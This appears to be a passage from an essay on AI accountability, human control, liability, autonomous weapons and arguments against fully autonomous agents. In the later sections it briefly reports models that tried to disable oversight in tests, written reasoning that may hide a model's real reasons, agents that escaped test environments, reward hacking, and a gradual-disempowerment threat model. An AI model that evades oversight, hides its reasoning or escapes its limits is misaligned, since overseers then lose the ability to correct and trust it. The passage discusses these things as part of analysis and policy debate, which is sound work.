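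People might also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept a prestigious office on condition that they answer for whatever the machine does. Nyholm and Lang suggest that people involved in medical AI take on some moral responsibility for harm even when they are not strictly blameworthy. A volunteer can explain, apologise, pay and put things right. It is much less clear that agreeing to take the blame can make someone deserve it, since confessing does not make an innocent person guilty.

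### Control when nobody is watching

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It requires people, and not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use force, and so to remain morally responsible for them. Policymakers liked the phrase, but engineers could not design for it without knowing what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define it by two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

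- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, it would have behaved differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands that others may justifiably hold those effects against them.

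An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies illustrates a failure of tracking. Its answers were good, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. The hospital's module failed in the same way. People wanted it to respond to stolen passwords, but it responded to logins from two places. Such logins usually accompany theft, but they did not that night.

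Tracing resembles how people judge a drunk driver, whose responsibility they trace back to the decision to drink before driving. It can fail even when the people involved have all the necessary knowledge between them. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no single person meets both parts of the condition. Likewise, the software company's engineers might know that their tests miss unusual events, while the hospital's manager accepts responsibility for patients but assumes that somebody checked the code.

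Neither condition requires a person to take part while the system is running. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone distant in space and time can have control in the moral sense, and that being in the loop is not enough for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a self-driving car without human supervision might stay under meaningful human control if it had a lane of its own, signs it could read and few surprises. They doubt the same is true of systems on present-day battlefields, or of systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that may no longer follow people's reasons.

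Some systems that operate without a human could meet the definition. A good candidate is a nightly agent that corrects one type of minor coding fault and has a reliable check on its work. An Automaton that rewrites its own instructions would probably not qualify. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop, tracked its attendance policy only when somebody reminded it.

A software factory falls between these cases. To meet the tracing condition, the company would need someone who knows how its agents tend to fail, what the scenarios leave out and where customers use the product, and who accepts that they will answer for the product. That person might not need to read the code. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that managers who knowingly put an unpredictable car on the road are responsible for what it does, even if nobody can explain its behaviour. Tracking is harder to establish, because the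 company needs evidence of how the software behaves in situations that no scenario covers.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them, so a company and its critics could apply it to the same product and disagree. Meeting the definition also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it. There is no responsibility gap in that case, because the commander is plainly to blame.

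### The person nearest the accident

Keeping a person in the loop can put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame even though they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

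In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with an operator on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the accident to a failure in the car's sensing system and criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow idea of control. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The operator bore some blame for looking at a phone, but Uber chose a design that relied on long, uneventful watching, which Bainbridge had warned people cannot keep up.

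Approval prompts for coding agents could have the same effect. If a programmer approved a command that wiped a customer's database, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study might have done, the log would record a person's approval. The prompt would have done little to protect the customer, but it would let the agent's maker blame the programmer. Sparrow raises a related doubt about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to identify the target when deciding whether to fire. If the computer is wrong, it may be unfair to blame the pilot, even though the pilot made the final decision.

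Removing the overseer does not necessarily remove the crumple zone, even at a company that advertises "no humans". The hospital's software had no human in the loop, so the nurse was the person nearest the accident, and an investigation that looked only at the second dose would blame the nurse. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that supposedly autonomous systems often rely on hidden workers, such as data annotators and junior operators on short contracts, who may be exposed to liability when something fails.

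If one person is to own each decision to release agent-written software, as has been proposed, that person needs enough time to examine the evidence, enough knowledge to judge it and the authority to refuse. Otherwise, the company has only decided in advance who will take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens' volunteer would be in the same position, except that the volunteer would have agreed to it.

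### What the law and contracts say

It is easier to compensate victims than to assign blame. Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay for harm without finding that anyone there was careless. Leveringhaus gives a military example of an institution paying without being blamed. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians. He acted alone and outside the chain of command, but the United States still compensated the victims.

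Courts can also reject the excuse that the software made the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Medsker and Virmani explain that this excuse fails in general because an agent can delete a company's live systems only if people have trained it, given it permission and put it to work.

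Liability is less settled for software that no person has read. According to Stanford Law School's February 2026 article, American law has traditionally dealt with faulty software through product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties, none of which was designed for code without a human reviewer. If such code caused an access-control product to fail, a claimant might make a claim against the engineers who designed the process, the developer of the AI model or the company that sold the product. The article finds no clear answer as to which of them would be liable.

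Stanford Law School's article reports that the contract terms for AI-built products are also virtually identical to those that have accompanied software for decades. The seller supplies the product "AS IS" and limits what it must pay if the product fails. Customers therefore accept the same terms whether or not engineers checked the code.

Such a limit can remove a company's financial reason to be careful. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that does $40 million of harm, and that having engineers read the code would halve the chance at a cost of $150,000 a year. A company that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose

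1% × $40 million = $400,000 a year

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a loss to customers, and human review would halve that chance. If the company is fully liable, review reduces its expected loss by $200,000, which is more than review costs. If the contract limits the company's liability to $500,000, its expected loss is only 1% × $500,000 = $5,000. Review would then save $2,500, which is less than it costs, so the company would do better without it, although the danger to customers is the same in both cases. Even full liability would not require human review, because the company could instead buy another automated test if that halved the chance more cheaply.

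Stanford Law School's article suggests that a confident company could offer a new kind of warranty, based on its satisfaction scores or on how many situations its scenarios cover. No company had done so when the article appeared. Insurers had no category for software produced without human review, and investors would probably see an unusual warranty as an unnecessary risk.

Medsker and Virmani report that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and that a proposal to amend the AI Act has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027 or 2028. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and does not require a victim to prove carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The injured patient could use the directive to claim against the software company, which could not avoid liability through its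 contract with the hospital. The patient would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, although courts can presume this in some technically complex cases. The directive does not cover the hospital's own financial losses, so the contract still matters for those.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability alone, because it applies only after provable harm and a rich company may treat compensation as a cost of doing business. They also worry that making AI systems legal persons, as a 2017 European Parliament resolution suggested, could draw attention away from the people who design and use them.

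Treating an agent as a legal person is easier to imagine if it has its own wallet, since it could pay damages itself. But its owner could regularly move the profits elsewhere, leaving victims to sue an agent with almost no money. The law could make the owner pay whatever the agent could not, but then victims would gain little from the agent being a legal person.

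## Decisions that may need a human being

Blame and compensation matter only once something has gone wrong. If an agent decides at least as well as the best person would, does it still matter that no person took part?

Most objections to removing people are about error, such as a classifier misreading what a user wants, and a good enough agent would resolve all of them. An objection in principle would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake. Asking whether someone would drop their objection if the agent had a better record than people shows which kind it is. A defendant who objects to an automated judge because it misreads evidence should accept one that reads evidence well, while a defendant who thinks that only another person may send them to prison should still object to it.

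Autonomous weapons are the hardest case, because nobody can undo a killing and the person who dies never agreed to let a machine decide. These weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance quoted in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Arkin's case for machines that obey the laws of war

The main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is humanitarian. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin starts from how soldiers actually behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting someone or damaging property without need. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all civilians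 deserve dignity and respect. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain.
2. Soldiers break these laws partly because they are afraid, angry or vengeful, and partly because they see what they expect to see.
3. A machine has no such emotions and need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot.
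4. It can also combine information from more sources than a person could follow.
5. Machines could therefore come to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.
6. If they do, armies will have a strong moral reason to use them.

Arkin cites the USS *Vincennes* as an example of the trouble with expectations. In 1988 its crew mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

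Arkin proposed making machines obey the law with an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack before the weapon fires. The weapon may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one order requires it. Claude Code's classifier similarly screens commands after the agent proposes them and before they run.

The third premise is true but only partly supports Arkin's conclusion, because a machine without fear may still misidentify people. A tank is fairly easy to recognise, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier trying to surrender. In 2022 Leveringhaus found it hard to see how a machine could ever make that judgement, but AI has since improved too much to safely rule this out. A fair test would compare soldiers and machines under the same conditions, but armies seldom publish how often their soldiers misidentify people.

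Leveringhaus has other worries that greater accuracy would not remove. Soldiers would still do whatever the machines could not, so human wrongdoing would continue alongside any machine errors. An armed system can also do far more damage than one soldier. And someone has to be able to switch it off after the war, which may be hard if it is an autonomous submarine hiding in the high seas. These are good reasons not to use such weapons now, and Arkin partly agrees, having supported a moratorium until machines can outperform soldiers. But they are all objections to weapons that go wrong or that nobody can recall.

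### Killed by something that cannot know what a life is

The dignity objection applies even to a weapon that works perfectly. The philosopher Peter Asaro set out one version in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave another in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Sparrow's argument was about who would take the blame, whereas this one is about the person who dies. Put together, it runs:

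1. Killing someone is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether there is good enough reason to do it.
2. Considering this properly means grasping what a life is and what its loss would mean.
3. A machine can check whether a target meets its criteria, but it cannot grasp that.
4. Death by a machine's decision is therefore arbitrary, even if the target was a lawful one.

Asaro compares the decision to kill someone to a trial. Even correct verdicts would not give defendants justice if no person had weighed the evidence, and Asaro thinks the same is true of decisions to kill. Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death.

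Today's language models give some reason to doubt the third premise, because they can discuss grief and the value of a life at length. A defender of the objection has to reply that talking about death is not enough, and that the decider must be able to die, or at least have something to lose. That view is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on what kind of thing the machine is, so the objection would no longer apply to a machine that had something to lose.

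Leveringhaus objects to the argument on different grounds. A programmer who deploys a weapon to kill enemy combatants has already decided that combatants will die. The machine only selects which ones, and in war that has always been largely a matter of chance. When an artillery operator fires a mortar at enemy positions, nobody may ever know why it killed one soldier and not another. The NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war never saw the people below and probably were not thinking mainly about the value of life. A landmine is triggered by pressure and understands nothing. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which is an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

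This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a victim is entitled to a killer who sees them as an individual. It is weaker against the more modest demand that a person judge the situation in which the killing happens. An artillery operator aims at a particular position at a particular time, but an autonomous weapon that patrols a border for three months may fire in circumstances no one has considered, such as when a wedding party crosses with an armed escort. Under this version of the objection, a commander could release a weapon against one convoy for ten minutes but could not leave it running for three months.

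Anti-personnel mines are the closest comparison to the weapon on the border, and most countries have agreed to ban them. But governments did so mainly because mines go on killing and maiming civilians for decades, so the ban is poor evidence that people object to mindless killing as such and gives Asaro and Heyns little support. The ban on blinding lasers is better evidence that even combatants have some claim to decent treatment. However, it concerns what a weapon does to a body, and a bullet does the same thing whether a person or a machine fires it.

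### Whether victims would rather be spared

A civilian might reasonably care more about staying alive than about how an attacker decides to kill. Suppose that soldiers kill 50 civilians in 1,000 attacks and that machines would kill 30 in the same attacks. Someone who lives in the town and doesn't know where the next attack will fall faces a 40% lower risk if the army sends machines. Anyone who objects to the machines on behalf of that person's dignity is asking them to accept the higher risk so that, if they are killed, they die in a more dignified way.

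The 30 civilians killed by the machines may not all be among the 50 that soldiers would have killed. If soldiers would have killed only 15 of them, the machines spare 35 people and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived. Those 15 have a complaint, but so does the rare driver killed by an airbag, and few people think carmakers should remove airbags. The number of attacks matters more. If an army attacks twice as often because it no longer risks its own soldiers, the machines kill 60 civilians instead of 50. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can tell whether a weapon leads to more wars, but thinks autonomous weapons would suit small, secret attacks that the public never debates.

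According to some moral theories, if killing by machine violates a person's dignity, saving other people does not make it right. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it must accept that more civilians may die. It is also hard to explain whose dignity is at stake if everyone in the town would prefer the machines.

### Mercy and the chance to refuse

Leveringhaus assumes less in his own argument. Soldiers have often chosen not to fire on enemies they had a right to kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described not shooting a man who ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at fascists, but he saw this man as a fellow creature rather than a fascist. An out-of-the-loop weapon would have fired, because no human can reconsider once it has selected a target.

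On this view, using the weapon on the man in the trench does not wrong him, because he was a legitimate target. Something of value is still lost, because even permissible killing can be worth avoiding. Since his argument does not depend on anyone's rights being violated, Leveringhaus allows that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. He also admits that the loss began with earlier weapons. A bomber pilot still has to press a button, but someone supervising a fast automatic weapon may have almost no time to override it.

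Designers could program a weapon to spare soldiers who are half-dressed, asleep or running away, and such a rule would also have saved the man with the trousers. But someone would have had to anticipate his situation. The freedom to disobey that lets a soldier spare someone also lets him commit murder. Arkin's governor is meant to prevent such murders by blocking unlawful attacks. However, whoever controls the software can change its rules, whereas a ruler who wants an army to fire on its own citizens has to persuade thousands of people.

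### The rules on autonomous weapons in late 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called such machines "morally repugnant" in 2019 and wanted a legally binding agreement in 2026. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without one. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will draft it, and JURIST reports that states put off deciding whether it will be binding.

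The disagreement in Geneva partly follows the philosophical one. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary standards. Those laws mainly concern whom an attack targets and harms, and Arkin would judge a machine in the same way. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a standard that an accurate weapon might still fail to meet.

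Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should consider a process outside the convention in which no single country could block the rest. Campaigners took that route with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. They got a strong treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined it, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not include the countries building most of them.

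American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to work out what is appropriate. Systems must also prove reliable under realistic conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, so it may be hard to tell a weapon's category from its hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons able to run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them.

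Those restrictions are under pressure. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's stated aims included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could weaken safeguards such as limits on where a weapon operates and the ability to stop it. Gallego's six questions are about matters such as friendly fire, enemy manipulation and harm to civilians in allied countries, and none is about whether a machine may decide to kill at all. By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term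 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

AI companies have tried to set limits through their contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took action against it, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum went further by ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026).

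Anthropic refused because of the risk of error. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. A limit based on reliability no longer applies once models become reliable enough. It also binds only the company that sets it, so the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. Legislation would last longer, but the Arms Control Association says the Senate panel's draft rules face an uncertain path through Congress. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

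### The right to a human decision

In civilian life a wrong decision can often be corrected, so a human might be needed only on appeal. European law already works partly this way. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

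The exceptions to Article 22 make it look more like a safeguard against mistakes than a right in principle, even though it applies however accurate the software is. If only a person could legitimately refuse someone a loan, it would be odd to let a bank's contract change that. A careless human signature can defeat the purpose of the rule, as Baum and Laux pointed out. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it.

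One reason to have a person decide, even when software is just as accurate, is that people want to be heard. An applicant may need to explain that the missed payments date from a month in hospital, which no box on the form covers. Older software could not take in such an explanation, but a language model can. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked ordinary people to judge the fairness of imagined legal proceedings. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave reasons people could follow. The gap also seemed to come more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine could not treat them with respect. Opinions about imagined cases cannot establish what is fair, but they suggest that much of the public's discomfort is about error.

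Giving reasons is harder to hand over to software. Both models and people can give fluent explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers, but an official who gives a reason can be cross-examined about it and is then under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. If mercy means making good exceptions to a rule, software might do that more evenly than the American judges in Green's review, whose leniency depended partly on race, but if it means freely choosing not to punish when one could have insisted on it, only a person can show it.

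In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to being judged in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be tried under it. Software cannot be in that position, however accurate it becomes. This may be the best argument in principle for leaving some decisions to humans. It is strong for criminal punishment, where a community condemns one of its own members, but very weak for parking fines.

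In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. Human decisions are often biased and opaque too, and Huq would replace the right with one to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Appeals to a human can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose software refuses 100 applicants, 95 of them correctly, and all 100 appeal to a person who gets 85% of cases right. The reviewer approves about 4 of the 5 who were wrongly refused, but also about 14 who should have been turned down. That trade-off is bad for a bank but may be good for an asylum system, because sending a refugee back to be tortured is a far worse mistake than letting in someone who did not qualify.

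Huq's alternative also requires someone to check whether the machine is well calibrated. A refused applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether it belongs to the 95 or the 5. Only an auditor with thousands of cases can check the whole system, whereas anyone can ask to speak to a person. For routine decisions, an accurate system with independent audits and an effective appeal would probably serve people better than a guarantee that a person signs each decision. A different system could hear the appeal if it did so as well as a person, but an applicant has little reason to believe it can until someone outside the bank has tested it.

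## Whether fully autonomous agents should be built

Some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents for any purpose. This is broader than the objections to automated judges, autonomous weapons or unread code, which each concern one kind of work. These researchers do not all mean the same thing by "fully autonomous", and their argument is much stronger on some meanings than on others.

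### Risks and benefits sorted by value

For *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They then listed the values those claims involved, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and ended up with 14. For each value, they asked what happens as an agent moves up their five levels to the top one, where a model writes and runs new code. They found three patterns, and some values fit more than one:

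| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk exists at every level, because it comes from the underlying model | A model that learned from unfair data may treat people unfairly even if it only answers questions |
| More autonomy brings more benefit and more risk | An agent that takes more steps by itself can save more time, but its errors take longer to trace and fix |
| More autonomy makes an existing risk worse | An agent with access to someone's phone calls and social media could publish an intimate conversation |

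Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each increase in an agent's autonomy takes some control away from people.
2. The less control people have, the greater the risks, above all to human life.
3. Some benefits grow too, but agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
4. Full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms.
5. Developers should therefore stop short of it.

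Sorting by value is a good way to find risks, but it records only whether a risk rises, not by how much. A risk that goes from one in a million to two in a million counts the same as one that goes from 1% to 50%, so the method cannot show that the harms of full autonomy outweigh its benefits. Mitchell and colleagues are most specific about what changes at the top level of autonomy when they discuss security. At the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block messages to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open a breach that no developer foresaw.

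The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when, according to the paper, American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The paper's footnote cites an account of a similar scare in 1979.

This is good evidence for an independent check before an irreversible action. The people involved had other warning systems and enough time to consult them. The incident is much weaker evidence for keeping people involved in everything an agent does. Having people in the loop did not prevent the crew of the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner.

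### The ability to write code and the absence of limits

Coding agents such as Claude Code are already fully autonomous by the wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table. If the objection is to the ability to write and run code, it applies to software that many programmers use daily and that most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found helpful, so the claim of "no clear benefit" is hard to defend.

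The stricter definition in their text covers only agents without such limits, and they worry about giving these agents "complete freedom" to write and run code. This objection is much more plausible, but a developer could meet it without keeping anyone in the loop. Karpathy's autoresearch agent runs unwatched but may edit only one file, so it is not fully autonomous by this definition.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) answers Mitchell and colleagues in a similar way. It defends agents that act for people across the web, provided they stay within the scope the user has delegated, carry credentials that show whom they represent, and have a legal duty to serve that person's interests. An agent authorized to spend $200 on a train ticket could buy one without asking, but could not open a bank account. The paper accepts that agents might still collude and that one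 agent's failure might cause others to fail.

The two sides therefore disagree more about whether limits on agents will hold than about whether agents need them. An agent that can write code has more ways to get around a restriction. According to a Reuters report in December, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and into other systems. A developer who relies on limits instead of human oversight should have to test whether the agent can escape them and consider what it could reach if it did.

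### Agents that choose their own goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently. It takes three levels from a 1990 model of intelligent control: achieving objectives set by others, adapting to a changing environment, and developing one's own objectives. It calls a system fully autonomous if the system develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Writing code does not make an agent fully autonomous under this definition, so Claude Code does not qualify, but an agent that wrote no code could if it developed its own objectives.

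They offer 12 arguments, three of which are more convincing together than separately:

1. A system that can change its objectives may adopt one that harms people, possibly on a scale that threatens humanity.
2. People can correct this only if they notice it and can still intervene.
3. In tests, leading models tried to disable oversight when researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal.
4. The reasoning a model writes down may leave out part of what led to its answer, so people may not notice.
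5. It is therefore too dangerous to let such a system run without oversight.

The tests in step 3 show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Steps 3 and 4 also give reason to doubt the proposed remedy, because a person who reads a model's explanations may offer little protection if the model can hide its reasons and interfere with oversight. The overseer would need evidence the model cannot edit and a way to stop the model that it cannot tamper with.

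Some of the other arguments are weaker. Adewumi and colleagues point out that the OECD's count of AI incidents in the news stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose above 600 from early 2023. But the rise began soon after ChatGPT's release, when far more people started using and writing about AI, and the figures do not separate autonomous systems from others. They also argue that employers should keep human overseers even where full automation would be profitable, because this is humane and gives workers a chance to learn new skills. These are reasons to help workers, but paid training might do that better than an unnecessary oversight job.

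They also answer six arguments for full autonomy:

| Argument for full autonomy | Adewumi and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| People are a bottleneck, so removing them would speed up progress | People would become redundant and lose their sense of value |
| Developers can make AI friendly to humans from the start | They already try, and their methods have led to flattery and reward hacking |
| Laws and company safety rules will control the risks | These help, but do not guarantee safety |
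| Agents can cooperate and avoid interfering with people's goals | An agent that can change its goals may stop cooperating |
| A truly autonomous agent would be ethical, as Kant's theory of autonomy implies | Humans are autonomous and often behave badly |
| AI cannot change its own final goals, so there is nothing to fear | Reconsidering goals is a mark of intelligence, and recent tests suggest that AI can do it |

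The reply about progress is the least convincing. A patient waiting for a new drug would probably not accept a delay meant to make researchers feel needed. The reply to Kant also fails, because for Kant a person who acts wrongly is not acting autonomously. A better reply would be that nobody knows how to build or recognise an agent that is autonomous in Kant's sense, and that the agents companies are selling are not autonomous in that sense.

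Adewumi and colleagues reject any expiry date for their position. But several of their arguments, such as those about bias and reward hacking, would no longer apply if developers solved those problems. A permanent ban needs a reason that would still hold if the technology improved. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) suggests one, which is that people may be entitled to keep some choices between competing values for themselves, even if an agent could make them. For example, if a city must choose between building cheap homes and keeping a park, an agent could forecast the effects of each choice, but the residents have to live with the result and have a claim to decide. This supports keeping people in charge of goals that affect others, but not requiring someone to approve each step towards those goals.

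### When a person makes the outcome worse

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk rises as people cede control assumes that people use control well. Whether they do depends on how often they correct the agent and how often they overrule it when it was right. If a person reviews every decision, then

share of wrong decisions = a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × s

A person overseeing an agent reduces the number of errors only if a × c is greater than (1 − a) × s, where a is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the person corrects, and s is the share of correct decisions that the person changes to wrong ones.

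Take a reviewer who corrects half of the agent's mistakes:

| Agent's decisions that are wrong | Correct decisions the reviewer can spoil before doing more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The better the agent is, the more careful the reviewer has to be. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions greatly helps an agent that is wrong 20% of the time, but makes the results worse for an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. The American judges in Green's review, who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, may have been reviewers of this kind.

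The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is often wrong. Someone who can stop a missile launch but not order one may be worth having even if they block many correct decisions, because one wrong launch would be worse than any number of delays. A veto is less safe when doing nothing is also dangerous. For example, a passenger who could block a car's emergency braking would sometimes cause a crash.

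People may also be too slow to approve each of an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues list helping a blind person use a busy staircase as one possible benefit of agents. Such an agent could not wait for a remote supervisor to approve each warning, although its user should be able to turn it off.

In other cases there are too few people to do the work. A hospital might have 400 brain scans to read in one night, 20 of which show bleeding that needs immediate treatment. A specialist who never misses a bleed but can read only 100 scans would find about five. An agent that reads all 400 and catches 90% of bleeds would find 18. If the specialist must read every scan before the patient gets a result, about 15 people with bleeds will have to wait. The hospital would do better to let the agent read every scan and have the specialist confirm the ones it flags.

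These cases justify removing people from many individual decisions, but none requires an agent that nobody can stop. The hospital loses nothing by being able to turn its agent off. Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is therefore much easier to defend if "control" means the power to stop an agent and change its goals than if it means approving its actions.

### Institutions that no longer need people

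A wider objection would apply even if every agent did what its owner wanted and did it better than a person could. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work.
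3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that makes its money without workers can use it to lobby for laws that suit it.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps permanently.

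For more than a century, about 60% of output in the United States has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, so most people would have less influence over what companies produce.

Governments depend on people too. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education, and the child grows up to pay $400,000 in tax. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to run good schools. If machines do nearly all the work and the same person pays only $20,000, educating that person loses the government money, and it will keep the schools open only if voters insist or officials care. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Rulers also need soldiers and police officers,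 who can refuse orders that an automated force might carry out.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would give people money but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

This objection to taking people out of the loop is unusual because it does not depend on a fault in any particular agent. Andon Labs' café does not disempower anyone by letting Mona order the tomatoes, just as one car's exhaust does not make a city's air unfit to breathe. Any harm would come from millions of such decisions combined, most of them sensible for whoever makes them. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to those that do not.

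For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading such a law when it costs them more profit, and countries without the law may grow richer than those with it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the problem, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. They propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

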